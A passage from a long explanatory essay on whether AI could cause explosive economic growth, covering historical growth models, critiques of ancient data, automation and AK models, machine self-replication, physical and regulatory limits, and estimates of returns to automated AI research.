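| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 percent, against 10 percent for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But the model has eight adjustable numbers, several more than a hyperbola, so it ought to fit better.

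The economy grew about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next mode brings a similar jump, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Even at the slower rate, output would multiply by more than six million in a year. To estimate when the next mode would begin, Hanson assumed that the economy would grow by about as much during the industrial mode as it had during earlier ones. Depending on how he measured this growth, he got 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120.

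Hanson called the doubling time "remarkably precise," but the precision comes from the choice of model. When he instead added four exponentials together, the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to four years. The sample is also tiny, with only two economic transitions and a comparison between early human growth and the evolution of animal brains. In the abstract of another version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he still predicted a switch within a century or so to an economy that doubles at least monthly, with the change itself taking less than five years.

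### Adding chance to the hyperbola

Roodman, working for Open Philanthropy, returned to the hyperbola but added random shocks to output. His series for gross world product runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. In his model, output feeds back into its own growth, so each shock affects all later output. A plague can delay the takeoff by centuries, and a lucky run of inventions can bring it forward. In one simulated history the economy explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still has not exploded by AD 5000.

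His fit corresponds to a growth exponent of about 1.55. Starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure allows for the randomness of history but assumes the fitted model is correct, and the main dispute is whether a model of this form is right.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing the next figure with the model's simulated futures. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. All four figures since 1990 ranked low. So the model underestimates the industrial takeoff and overestimates recent growth.

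Recent growth has been well below what both models predict. Ignoring random variation, a curve with p = 1.55 and a singularity in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019 and 9 percent by the end of 2026. World output grew by 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over the period. Hanson's industrial mode fits no better, since it predicts growth rising towards nearly 12 percent. Both models may be where the population formula was around 1980, when its level still looked right but its growth rate was already wrong.

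Roodman does not expect infinite output, since the time new ideas take to spread is enough to rule it out. In a version of his model where growth uses up natural resources, the explosion turned into a collapse. He takes the model's infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could shoot up or plunge. If the old pattern does continue, he considers AI the most plausible way for that to happen.

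### How good are the ancient numbers?

These studies share a weakness in their early population data. Roman and Chinese censuses help with later dates, but estimates for dates before about 200 BC rest on archaeology and guesswork. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

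Estimates of ancient output are derived largely from estimates of population. Roodman's first entry is 4 million people multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400. Hanson's main source, the economic historian Brad De Long, inferred income from population growth. Kremer and De Long relied on the same historical atlas, by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, so agreement between Kremer and Hanson about the distant past is not independent confirmation.

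Kremer anticipated part of this worry. He showed that random errors should hide the pattern rather than create it. If a historian underestimates population at one date, growth after that date looks too fast, so low population seems to go with high growth. He also found the same relationship in three other data sets. This answers the worry about random errors, but does less to rule out the possibility that everyone who compiled such figures relied on similar guesses.

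Whether growth appears to have accelerated can depend on a single population estimate. In Kremer's table, population grew from 170 million in the year 1 to 425 million in 1500. At that rate it would have grown 450-fold over the 10,000 years before the year 1, but in the table it grew only about 42-fold, so growth seems to have sped up. If the true figure for the year 1 was 50 percent higher, the later rate implies only 30-fold growth over the earlier period, compared with 64-fold in the corrected table, and the acceleration disappears. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends continuous acceleration against Garfinkel, accepts that an error of this size could easily have occurred.

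When Garfinkel fitted a power law to the population data up to 1700, he got a growth exponent between about 0.8 and 1.5, a range that includes 1, which corresponds to plain exponential growth. He puts little weight on this estimate either, because the data are poor.

### One curve or a few jumps

Garfinkel's second objection would stand even if the data were better. A long period of slow growth followed by a jump to faster growth can look much like a hyperbola, especially with few data points. He thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the evidence at least as well as 10,000 years of acceleration. Farming societies got their energy from plants and animals, moved goods and news no faster than wind or horses could carry them, and did almost no organised research. Once those conditions changed, growth could surge without a long-standing trend of acceleration.

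Christiano replied that a series of jumps needs more adjustable numbers, so a good fit should count as weaker evidence. He also thinks the figures after 1500, which are the best available, look more like continuous acceleration than like a few exponentials joined together. He thinks a long list of changed conditions weakens the case for a jump, because it doesn't explain why they all changed at once. Garfinkel answered that they evidently did change within a few centuries, and that one change may have set off another. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's theory that trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal powered them. Even the figures after 1500 partly reflect a windfall, since potatoes and maize from the Americas helped to feed a larger population.

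In the online discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Roodman argued that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to output, which means p = 2. Any p above 1 leads to a singularity, so rejecting p = 2 does not rule one out. Roodman also found it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and that the episodes may all be in the past. If more episodes are to come, Hanson's pattern can also lead to a singularity. When each mode lasts for a similar number of doublings and its doubling time is a hundred times shorter than the previous one's, infinitely many modes fit into a finite period. Hanson considers an infinite series unreasonable and expects physical limits to stop it.

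Garfinkel and Christiano ended up closer than they first appeared. Garfinkel considers the two readings about equally plausible. Christiano's conclusion from history about another takeoff is "maybe, maybe not," which he still regards as an important correction to the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past. The ancient data don't seem to support a much stronger conclusion.

### More than a century at 2 percent

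The most reliable part of the record shows no acceleration. In the countries with the most advanced technology, income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, and Open Philanthropy finds that recent growth has, if anything, been slower. US growth has been similarly steady over a 150-year record. Electricity and computers may have kept growth at 2 percent instead of raising it.

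How much a century of steady growth rates counts against an explosion depends on which account of the past is right. If growth followed a single hyperbola, the rate should have kept rising, so a flat century is strong evidence that the process has stopped. On Hanson's account, the rate is expected to stay steady within each growth mode. Farming societies grew slowly for thousands of years, which gave no sign of the faster growth that followed.

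Kremer's model suggests why hyperbolic growth stopped. The model relies on higher output leading to a larger population, which no longer happens in rich countries. The long acceleration is therefore compatible with the steady 2 percent growth that followed, because the feedback loop between output and population had broken by then. Some economists argue that AI could restore the loop, since output can buy more machines that think even if it no longer leads to more births. On this argument, the historical record matters mainly as evidence that such a loop can work, though it cannot show that machines would restore it.

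Open Philanthropy also gives an argument that doesn't depend on a model. Growth has increased enormously over history for reasons that nobody fully understands, so we should assign some probability to it increasing again. This is fair, but it doesn't establish how likely another increase is, when it would happen or what would cause it.

### Two precedents

The Industrial Revolution is the best evidence that growth can accelerate sharply. In Hanson's simpler model, the doubling time of world output fell from 860 years under farming to 15 under industry. Income per person in Britain and the Netherlands had shown no sustained strong growth before about 1750, so someone extrapolating from the record at the time would not have predicted the acceleration. How far it departed from the earlier trend is disputed. In Roodman's model, 1820 is an outlier, but AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution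 a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) plots output against doubling time, in what it calls a very crude analysis, and finds 1820 almost exactly on trend.

The precedent is weaker on timing. World population growth took about two centuries to rise from under 0.5 percent a year around 1750 to 2 percent in the 1960s. A rise in economic growth to 20 or 30 percent a year within a decade would be far more abrupt in calendar time. Hanson would answer that a faster-growing economy should also change growth modes faster, but he has only two economic transitions to infer this from. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* concludes more modestly that, if industry was a new growth mode, it is worth asking whether there could be another.

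China's economy grew by close to 10 percent a year for about three decades after the market reforms of 1978, becoming about 17 times as large. This shows that a very large country can build factories, power stations and cities, and move hundreds of millions of people into new jobs, at the pace Amodei's lower figure would require, though no large economy has sustained growth anywhere near 30 percent a year.

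But China was catching up. It could adopt machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, and move farmers into factories, where they produced much more. This kind of growth slows as the gap closes, and the most technologically advanced countries have no one to copy. China's record is therefore poor evidence about how fast new technology can be developed.

China's growth of about ten percent a year after 1978 is evidence of how fast an economy can grow by adopting technology that already exists. If AI produced useful inventions much faster than firms could adopt them, even the richest countries would have a backlog to work through, much as China did in 1978. Human builders, managers and officials have achieved ten percent growth with such a backlog. Going much faster would probably require machines to do the building as well as the inventing.

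## Growth theory when machines can replace workers

China's boom needed people as well as machines, because somebody had to staff every new factory. In standard growth theory, machines alone could not have kept such a boom going. The case for AI-driven growth starts from the same theory but drops the assumption that machines can't replace workers.

### Why extra machines add less and less

In the model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956, an economy produces output Y with capital K and labour L, and invests part of its output in more capital. Each year, capital grows by

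dK/dt = sY − δK

where s is the saving rate and δ is depreciation, the share of capital that wears out in a year. Workers limit what the new capital can do. Open Philanthropy gives the example of handing out more and more laptops. Output rises at first, but eventually there is nobody left to use them.

In a common version of the model, output is proportional to K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where K is capital and L is labor. Doubling capital raises output by only 26 percent, but it doubles the cost of replacing what wears out. With 20 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation, capital stops growing once it reaches four times yearly output, because replacements then use up all the saving. After that, output per person grows only if technology improves. Saving more makes a country richer but doesn't permanently speed up its growth.

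### Output in proportion to capital

Now suppose that machines can do all the work, including building and running other machines. Doubling the machines also doubles the workforce, so output doubles:

Y = AK

Here A is the yearly output of each unit of capital, not the level of technology as in earlier equations. Economists call this the AK model. Putting it into Solow's investment equation gives

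growth = sA − δ

| Saving rate | Output per unit of capital | Depreciation | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.4 | 5% | 3% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 5% | 11% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 5% | 15% |
| 40% | 1.0 | 5% | 35% |

All four economies are fully automated. The first doubles in 23 years, no faster than the world economy grows today, while the last doubles in 2.3 years. Full automation removes the diminishing returns to capital that limit growth in Solow's model, but the growth rate still depends on how fast machines can reproduce themselves and how much of their output goes into making more machines.

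The United States had about $70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of output in 2019, or $0.29 of output per dollar of capital, according to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's review, *Explosive growth from AI automation*. If a machine economy had the same ratio and saved 20 percent of its output, it would grow by 0.7 percent a year.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys what would happen if AI automated production but not research. The 2025 revision concludes that growth would rise dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. This would happen even if machines were imperfect substitutes for workers, as long as the elasticity of substitution between the two, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, rose above 1. Today it is at most 1. Labour's share of income would fall towards zero, but wages could rise or fall.

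The machines would not have to be cheap, either. In one of their models, technology keeps raising the value of labour while the cost of a robot that can do a worker's job stays fixed, so at some point the robot becomes worth building. The United States has about $390,000 of capital per worker. If capital earns a third of income and robots last as long as other equipment, such a robot is worth building in the model at any price below about $780,000.

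If A, the output per unit of capital, stays fixed, growth is exponential. If A improves at a steady rate, growth is faster than exponential, but output doesn't become infinite in finite time. The acceleration can be slow. Suppose A starts at 0.4 and improves by 2 percent a year, with 20 percent of output saved and 5 percent of capital depreciating each year. The capital stock then grows by 3 percent a year at first, 11 percent after 35 years and 27 percent after 70.

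### How exact does the proportion have to be?

The Foundation for American Innovation objects that the AK model balances on a knife edge. If output rises with K to a power slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in. If the power is slightly above 1, output accelerates toward infinity. This is correct, but the slowdown can take a long time, depending on how far below 1 the power is. With a power of 0.95, an economy that starts out growing at 35 percent is still growing at 23 percent after capital has multiplied a thousandfold. With a power of 0.8, growth drops to 20 percent after a tenfold increase in capital and to 5 percent after a thousandfold one.

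Even if machines can replace workers, output may rise less than proportionally with capital, partly because nobody can manufacture more land. Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources at under 5 percent, which suggests that output is proportional to capital raised to a power of about 0.95. Long-run growth is then 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital earns a third of income and labour is fixed. Technological progress of 1 percent a year would eventually bring growth of 20 percent a year.

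The economy may take generations to reach that outcome. With the 20 percent saving and 1 percent technological progress in the first row of the table, growth takes about 85 years to reach even 10 percent. An explosion within a decade or two therefore requires machines that reproduce quickly from the start.

The acceleration could also fail for lack of saving. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that production needs buyers, and that owners who spent all their income on more capital would end up with something like China's empty housing developments. Trammell and Korinek answer part of this objection. Higher returns could make people save less, but with standard assumptions about how people value future consumption, saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. This shows that owners would want to keep investing, but it assumes that they could sell what the machines make.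 *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes machines' technical ability to replicate from their ability to sustain themselves financially.

### Labour that an economy can build

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy connects this theory to the long record of population and output. Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Machines have always been accumulable, and so were people until the demographic transition, which Davidson dates to around 1880. AI would make labour accumulable again, because an economy could spend its output on more AI workers.

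Davidson's argument for accelerating growth adds the discovery of better technology to the AK model. Copying every factory and its workforce doubles output, even if designs and methods stay the same. If the larger economy also discovers better ones, output more than doubles, and growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, as in Kremer's model.

He cautiously puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI arriving in time at more than 30 percent, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third. Together, these imply a probability above 10 percent for this century. Without such AI, he expects growth to slow as population growth does. AI has advanced a great deal since 2021, so the first estimate would probably be higher now. The second depends mostly on economics, so progress in AI is much weaker evidence about it.

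Erdil and Besiroglu ask how cheap AI workers would have to be. In one of their models, technology stands still, and the economy invests in both AI workers and ordinary capital. Ignoring depreciation, growth is approximately

1,262 × s / c^0.7

where c is the cost in dollars of an AI that does one person's work. They estimate c at $15,000, assuming software as efficient as the human brain and a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that cost, 20 percent saving gives growth of 30 percent.

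This result is sensitive to the cost. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is also plausible, c is ten times as high and growth falls to 6 percent. Growth falls to about 7 percent if every AI worker gets a $100,000 industrial robot. If capital wears out at 30 percent a year, explosive growth requires a saving rate of 40 percent. That depreciation rate looks more relevant, since their cost estimate assumes that chips last three years. But they expect the price of computing to keep halving every two and a half years or so, which would make even the higher costs low enough for explosive growth in a decade or two.

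### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine objections, assuming that AI can do most or all of the work people do. They express each verdict in words that stand for a range of probabilities.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% | The gains are enormous, and AI gets cheaper to train |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | The economy uses a small part of the land and energy available |
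| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | The last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% | Supervision would have to tie up a large share of tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past GDP estimates show little bias |
| New ideas become too hard to find | 1–10% | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas |
| People prefer human-made goods and services | 1–10% | Output could still rise about eightfold on pessimistic assumptions |
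| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them made labour accumulable |
| The laws of physics set limits | 1–10% | The limits are several orders of magnitude away |

Each of the nine objections has a small chance of succeeding, but if they were independent, the probability that at least one succeeds would be between 43 and 91 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent, because very capable AI would help to overcome many obstacles at once, and weak AI would make them all worse. They conclude that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if such AI arrives, which on their scale means 33 to 66 percent. They consider anything below 20 percent unreasonably low.

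The ranges are judgements, and some of the replies are stronger than others. Several replies depend on how much a few unautomated tasks hold back the rest, which is itself disputed.

### A loop that runs on data

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes a feedback loop that needs no researchers. Work produces data about how to do it, such as recorded customer calls or videos of operations. Training on this data makes machines better at the task, and firms switch to machines once they are cheaper than people. Better machines raise output, which produces more data.

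In one model, a machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the data collected on that task and η is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, for example, doubling productivity takes four times as much data. Despite these diminishing returns, economic output in the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that machines already do all the work, and ignore depreciation. Data grow by the amount of output each year, and capital grows by a fixed fraction of output, so capital ends up roughly proportional to data. Output is productivity times capital, or D^η × D. This gives

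dD/dt = kD^(1+η)

The growth exponent p is 1 + η, which is above 1 however steeply returns diminish. If capital is fixed instead, p is only η, and there is no singularity. Farboodi and colleagues find that automation is then slow in the long run, and people keep doing a "fat tail" of tasks because machines are not yet cheaper.

The singularity depends on several assumptions:

- A machine's productivity rises without limit as data accumulate.
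- Data never lose their value, and everyone who does the same task can use them immediately and for free.
- Data grow in proportion to output, even if the work is repetitive.
- With enough data, machines can do every task.

The first is the hardest to accept. It comes from research on language models, whose errors fall steadily as training data increase. Farboodi and colleagues link this to productivity by assuming that productivity is the inverse of the error, which they acknowledge is a substantial assumption. But a call-centre system that fails once in a million calls is not a thousand times as productive as one that fails once in a thousand, because the less reliable system already handles nearly all its calls well.

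If productivity has any ceiling, output can never exceed that ceiling times the capital stock. The model then becomes an AK model, and growth is at most exponential. Farboodi and colleagues point out that automation would still spread as capital became cheaper. That is a good reply to doubts about automation, but the ceiling still rules out a singularity. A fixed delay between collecting data and deploying a retrained machine should also prevent a singularity, as it does in models of AI research.

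The loop may still matter before any ceiling or delay takes effect. It could explain why A would rise during automation even without new inventions.

### How fast can machines copy themselves?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tries to measure the replication speed that the AK model does not specify. He uses US government tables from 2017 showing what 402 industries buy from one another, together with data on their equipment and buildings. Using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann, one can calculate from such tables the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything.

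If robots and chips replace workers but production methods otherwise stay the same, physical output doubles about once a year. Even with construction time included, it doubles in well under two years. If the economy reinvests only half its output, output doubles every 20 months, which is growth of about 52 percent a year. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips barely changes the result, because they make up a small fraction of total output.

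This is far faster than the 0.29 ratio for the United States would suggest, probably mainly because a large part of US capital is houses, offices and shops. Binder's machine economy makes mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories, so it has much less to copy.

*The Industrial Explosion* also estimates a doubling time of about one year for robot factories using current physical technology. A more detailed post in Binder's series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, lets production methods adapt to robots and gets four to eight months. These results are less independent than they look, since Open Philanthropy also published Davidson's report and funded Erdil and Besiroglu's.

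Binder's figures are for physical output, and he doesn't try to convert them to GDP. The difference could be large. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can build machines by themselves, but producing consumer goods and services still requires people. If capital has an exponent of one third in the consumer sector, a machine stock growing by 30 percent a year raises consumption by only about 10 percent a year.

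The calculation also describes an economy that already consists mostly of automated factories, unlike today's. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total production to take several years to double once AI can do all human cognitive work. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time, growing 19 percent a year, and two years to double again.

### Energy, land and materials

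Physical limits are a much stronger objection to a long growth explosion than to a short one. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand about 70-fold. If output grew by 30 percent a year and needed as much energy and land per unit as it does now, it would reach the land limit after 16 years and the energy limit after 26.

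Nobody would cover the whole planet with solar panels, and panels turn only about a fifth of sunlight into electricity. But even a 50-fold increase would allow 15 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

Raw materials look like a smaller problem. Mining accounts for only about 1 percent of output in Binder's machine economy, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. Oil is the exception, because an economy several times larger would use up the cheap reserves. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would make the doubling time closer to two years than one. Energy limits how fast the economy grows more than how large it can eventually get. Another post in *The AI Industrial Explosion* identifies energy as the tightest bottleneck with current technology, because power plants take a long time to produce as much energy as it took to build them.

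Natural resources earn a low share of income, but they could still constrain rapid growth. Trammell and Korinek note that energy is hard to replace with other inputs in the short run and becomes easier to replace over time. An economy that doubles every year or two has less time to adapt, so resources could become expensive well before they run out.

### Building time and permission

Construction delays reduce growth much more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow-growing one. Erdil and Besiroglu add an average delay between saving and finished investment to the AK model, and describe the effect as minor. But under their equations, a two-year delay would cut growth from 35 percent a year to 24 percent, and a five-year delay would cut it to 18 percent. In an economy growing by 3 percent a year, the five-year delay would cut growth by only about 0.3 percentage points.

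Robot production is still far below what replacing human workers on a large scale would require. Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* finds that output doubles about every three years on average across types of robot. The supply of high-precision gears currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times present output. Building the first 100 million humanoids would take 31 years if production doubled every three years, or 12 years if it doubled every year.

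That shorter figure is close to the sceptical view in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, where one participant expects 10 to 20 years between a working prototype and 100 million or a billion good robots. The participant points to Waymo, whose self-driving taxis work but will need years to replace most human drivers. Explosive growth could still follow a decade of preparation, but it could not come soon after the AI arrives unless machines that look nothing like people can do most of the work.

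Regulation could delay construction or keep people in jobs that machines can do, for example by requiring human supervision in courts and hospitals. Governments could also restrict the largest AI training runs, which use so much computing power that they are hard to hide. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such restrictions would last for decades, because better software and hardware would let more and more people train capable systems. They cite England's bans on exporting machines and on the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, which smugglers evaded and Parliament had repealed by the 1840s.

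The English ban is a poor guide to regulation at home, though, because it was meant to keep technology from foreigners, not to limit its use in England. A factory or power plant is also much harder to hide than a blueprint.

Binder replies that one permissive country would be enough, since it would soon outgrow the rest. The arithmetic supports this if that country can get the materials and equipment it needs. If a country with 5 percent of world output doubled its output every year while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent a year, it would account for 28 percent of world output after three years. The world economy would then be growing by about 30 percent a year.

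Regulation could slow growth without a worldwide ban. Ordinary planning rules, safety approvals and queues for grid connections would delay construction even if every government wanted the factories built. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, lengthening the average delay from one year to five lowers growth from 27 percent to 18 percent.

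## Growth theory when machines do the research

Machines that copy themselves can make an economy grow quickly, but its growth rate will not keep rising unless technology also improves. I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, which suggests that technology would improve faster and faster.

The argument shows that a feedback loop would exist. But each machine faces a harder job than its designer did, because earlier machines have already made the easier improvements. If the difficulty rises faster than the ability, each generation takes longer to design than the one before, and progress slows even though every machine is cleverer than its predecessor. Whether there is an explosion depends on how these two rates compare, and economists have spent decades trying to measure both for human research.

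### The idea equation

The usual equation comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, the economist who later wrote *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to software:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ sets the overall pace, whereas in Solow's model δ was the depreciation rate. As before, λ measures the response to research effort and β how fast ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, but λ is below 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work. If β is 0, a team of fixed size improves technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time technology doubles.

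Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = δL^λ / A^β

With human researchers, further progress gets harder as technology improves, because A is in the denominator. Growth stays constant only if the research workforce keeps growing, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If r is 2, doubling the total research effort doubles the level of technology twice.

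Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = cA for some constant c. Substituting this gives

growth rate = δc^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ is larger than β, which is the same threshold as before, r > 1. The 16.65-month singularity worked out earlier used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software efficiency makes research 2.64 times as fast and ideas 2.01 times as hard to find. Growth therefore speeds up by 31 percent, and the next doubling takes 24 percent less time.

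The substitution treats better software as more researchers rather than smarter ones. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world. Smarter researchers might contribute far more than extra ones, which would raise r. But intelligence has probably grown more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

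### How fast ideas get harder to find

The main evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers, and compared it with progress in several fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had not increased.

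Assuming that λ is 1, they put β at 3.1 for the whole economy and 0.2 for chips, which gives r values of about 0.3 and 5. So chip research, the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, also has very high returns. The number of transistors per chip grew more than a million-fold as research effort grew 18-fold.

The estimates for software lie between these two. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) collects several of them from Epoch AI's work.

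| Field | Measure of progress | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | Total factor productivity | 0.3 |
| Computer chess | Running efficiency | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | Running efficiency | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | Training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Solvers for logic problems | Running efficiency | 3.5 |
| Computer chips | Transistor density | 5 |

The wide range for software is a reason not to trust any single number. Language models are much newer than chess programs, and nobody knows which row they most resemble.

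### Estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill tried to estimate r for AI directly, using two measures of research effort. For the first, they counted published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing and compared the counts with estimates of how fast software in each field had improved. Their central estimates of r were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models. The uncertainty was very large, and the estimates as a group fell on both sides of 1.

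For the second, they used OpenAI's computing budget and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Each year, spending on computing multiplied by about 3.7, staff by 2.3 and the efficiency of language-model training by 3. A weight of two thirds on computing, roughly its share of research spending, implies that total research effort multiplied by about 3.2 a year. Efficiency grew slightly more slowly than effort, so r is 0.96.

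The two methods therefore disagree about which side of the threshold language models are on, and neither measures effort well. Counting papers on language misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which owe much to computer vision. Counting only OpenAI's resources misses academic research, where effort probably grew more slowly. Including it would raise r, and a rise of 5 percent would be enough to cross the threshold. Both methods also assume a steady rate of software progress, though reasoning models may have sped it up.

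The values λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 are central estimates from *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news account of the paper by 董, gives central estimates of r from about 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If returns like these persist after full automation, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

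The idea equation gives a similar figure. With these values, the growth rate rises tenfold after 15 to 17 months, depending on how one defines the starting pace. By then, nine tenths of the time before the model's growth rate becomes infinite has passed, and software is about 370 times as efficient as at the start. The forecast depends on r staying near 1.4 throughout that improvement, but the data come from a period when people did nearly all the research.

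A λ of 1.40 is also surprisingly high. At that value, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, while economists usually expect it to less than double. When effort and technology both grow steadily, only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from the data, but the date of the singularity depends on the difference between them. If both were half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the singularity would come after 33 months instead of 16.65.

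*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that AI automates research gradually instead of all at once. In this model, more capable AI can do a larger share of research tasks, while more efficient AI does more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. An explosion on fixed hardware needs fast progress in both, and neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, but that efficiency progress is right at the threshold. The explosion happens in 49 percent of simulations. Uncertainty about efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty in the outcome, accounting for 45 percent of the total.

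### Chips as well as software

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, writing for the research group Forethought, consider three feedback loops, in which AI could write better AI software, design better chips, or (with robots) build more chips. They estimate the probability that each loop would accelerate once AI does all the work, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

| Feedback loop | Their view of r | Chance of acceleration |
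| --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | About 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% |
| Chip design alone | Comfortably above 1 | 65% |
| Chip production alone | Robustly above 1 | 80% |
| Software and chip design | | 75% |
| All three | | 90% |

For chip design, they start from r = 5 for all research on hardware. They cut this to 3 because thinking accounts for only about 60 percent of that research, then double it to 6 because more computing power can also be used to train more capable AI. They lower that to 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. For chip production, they reason that twice as many robots can build twice as many new ones, so r is at least 1 even if robot technology never improves.

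In Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's account, the r values of loops that work together add up, so two loops that would each fizzle out alone can accelerate together. If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate on its own would be about 97 percent. They put it no higher than 90 percent because the loops could fail together. For example, all three would be weaker if greater intelligence turned out to help research little.

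These judgements come from what they call a rough research note, and are about whether each loop would accelerate, not how soon it would start. New software can take effect within weeks, but a new chip factory takes years, so the loop they judge most likely to accelerate is also the slowest to start.

### Two loops in one economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts these loops into a model of the whole economy. In the model, the AI workforce depends on the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software. AI does a share of the tasks in every sector, including research, and progress in one sector helps research in the others.

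This creates two reinforcing feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software and chips enlarge the AI workforce, which improves software and chips further. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and part of the extra output funds more chips and research. Davidson and colleagues call any super-exponential growth "explosive". It occurs when the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so that each dollar spent on running AI eventually generates more than a dollar of output.

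A simplified version shows how the condition works. Suppose the AI workforce grows by 1 percent, and ask how much further growth this causes in the long run. If AI does a share s of the tasks in software research, research effort rises by s percent, and software improves by r times as much. The same goes for chip research and for research in the rest of the economy. In the production of goods and services, labour earns about 60 percent of income, so output rises by 0.6 percent times the share of tasks AI does there. The economy then buys more chips in proportion to its extra output. Using r values of 1.4 for software, 5 for chips and 0.3 for other technology, growth is explosive if

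1.4 s(software) + 5 s(chips) + 0.3 s(other research) + 0.6 s(production) > 1

If AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the threshold is 1/7.3, or about 14 percent. Davidson and colleagues get 13 percent from their fuller model. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their column about the paper, adds that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in production. In the simplified model, the ratio is about eight.

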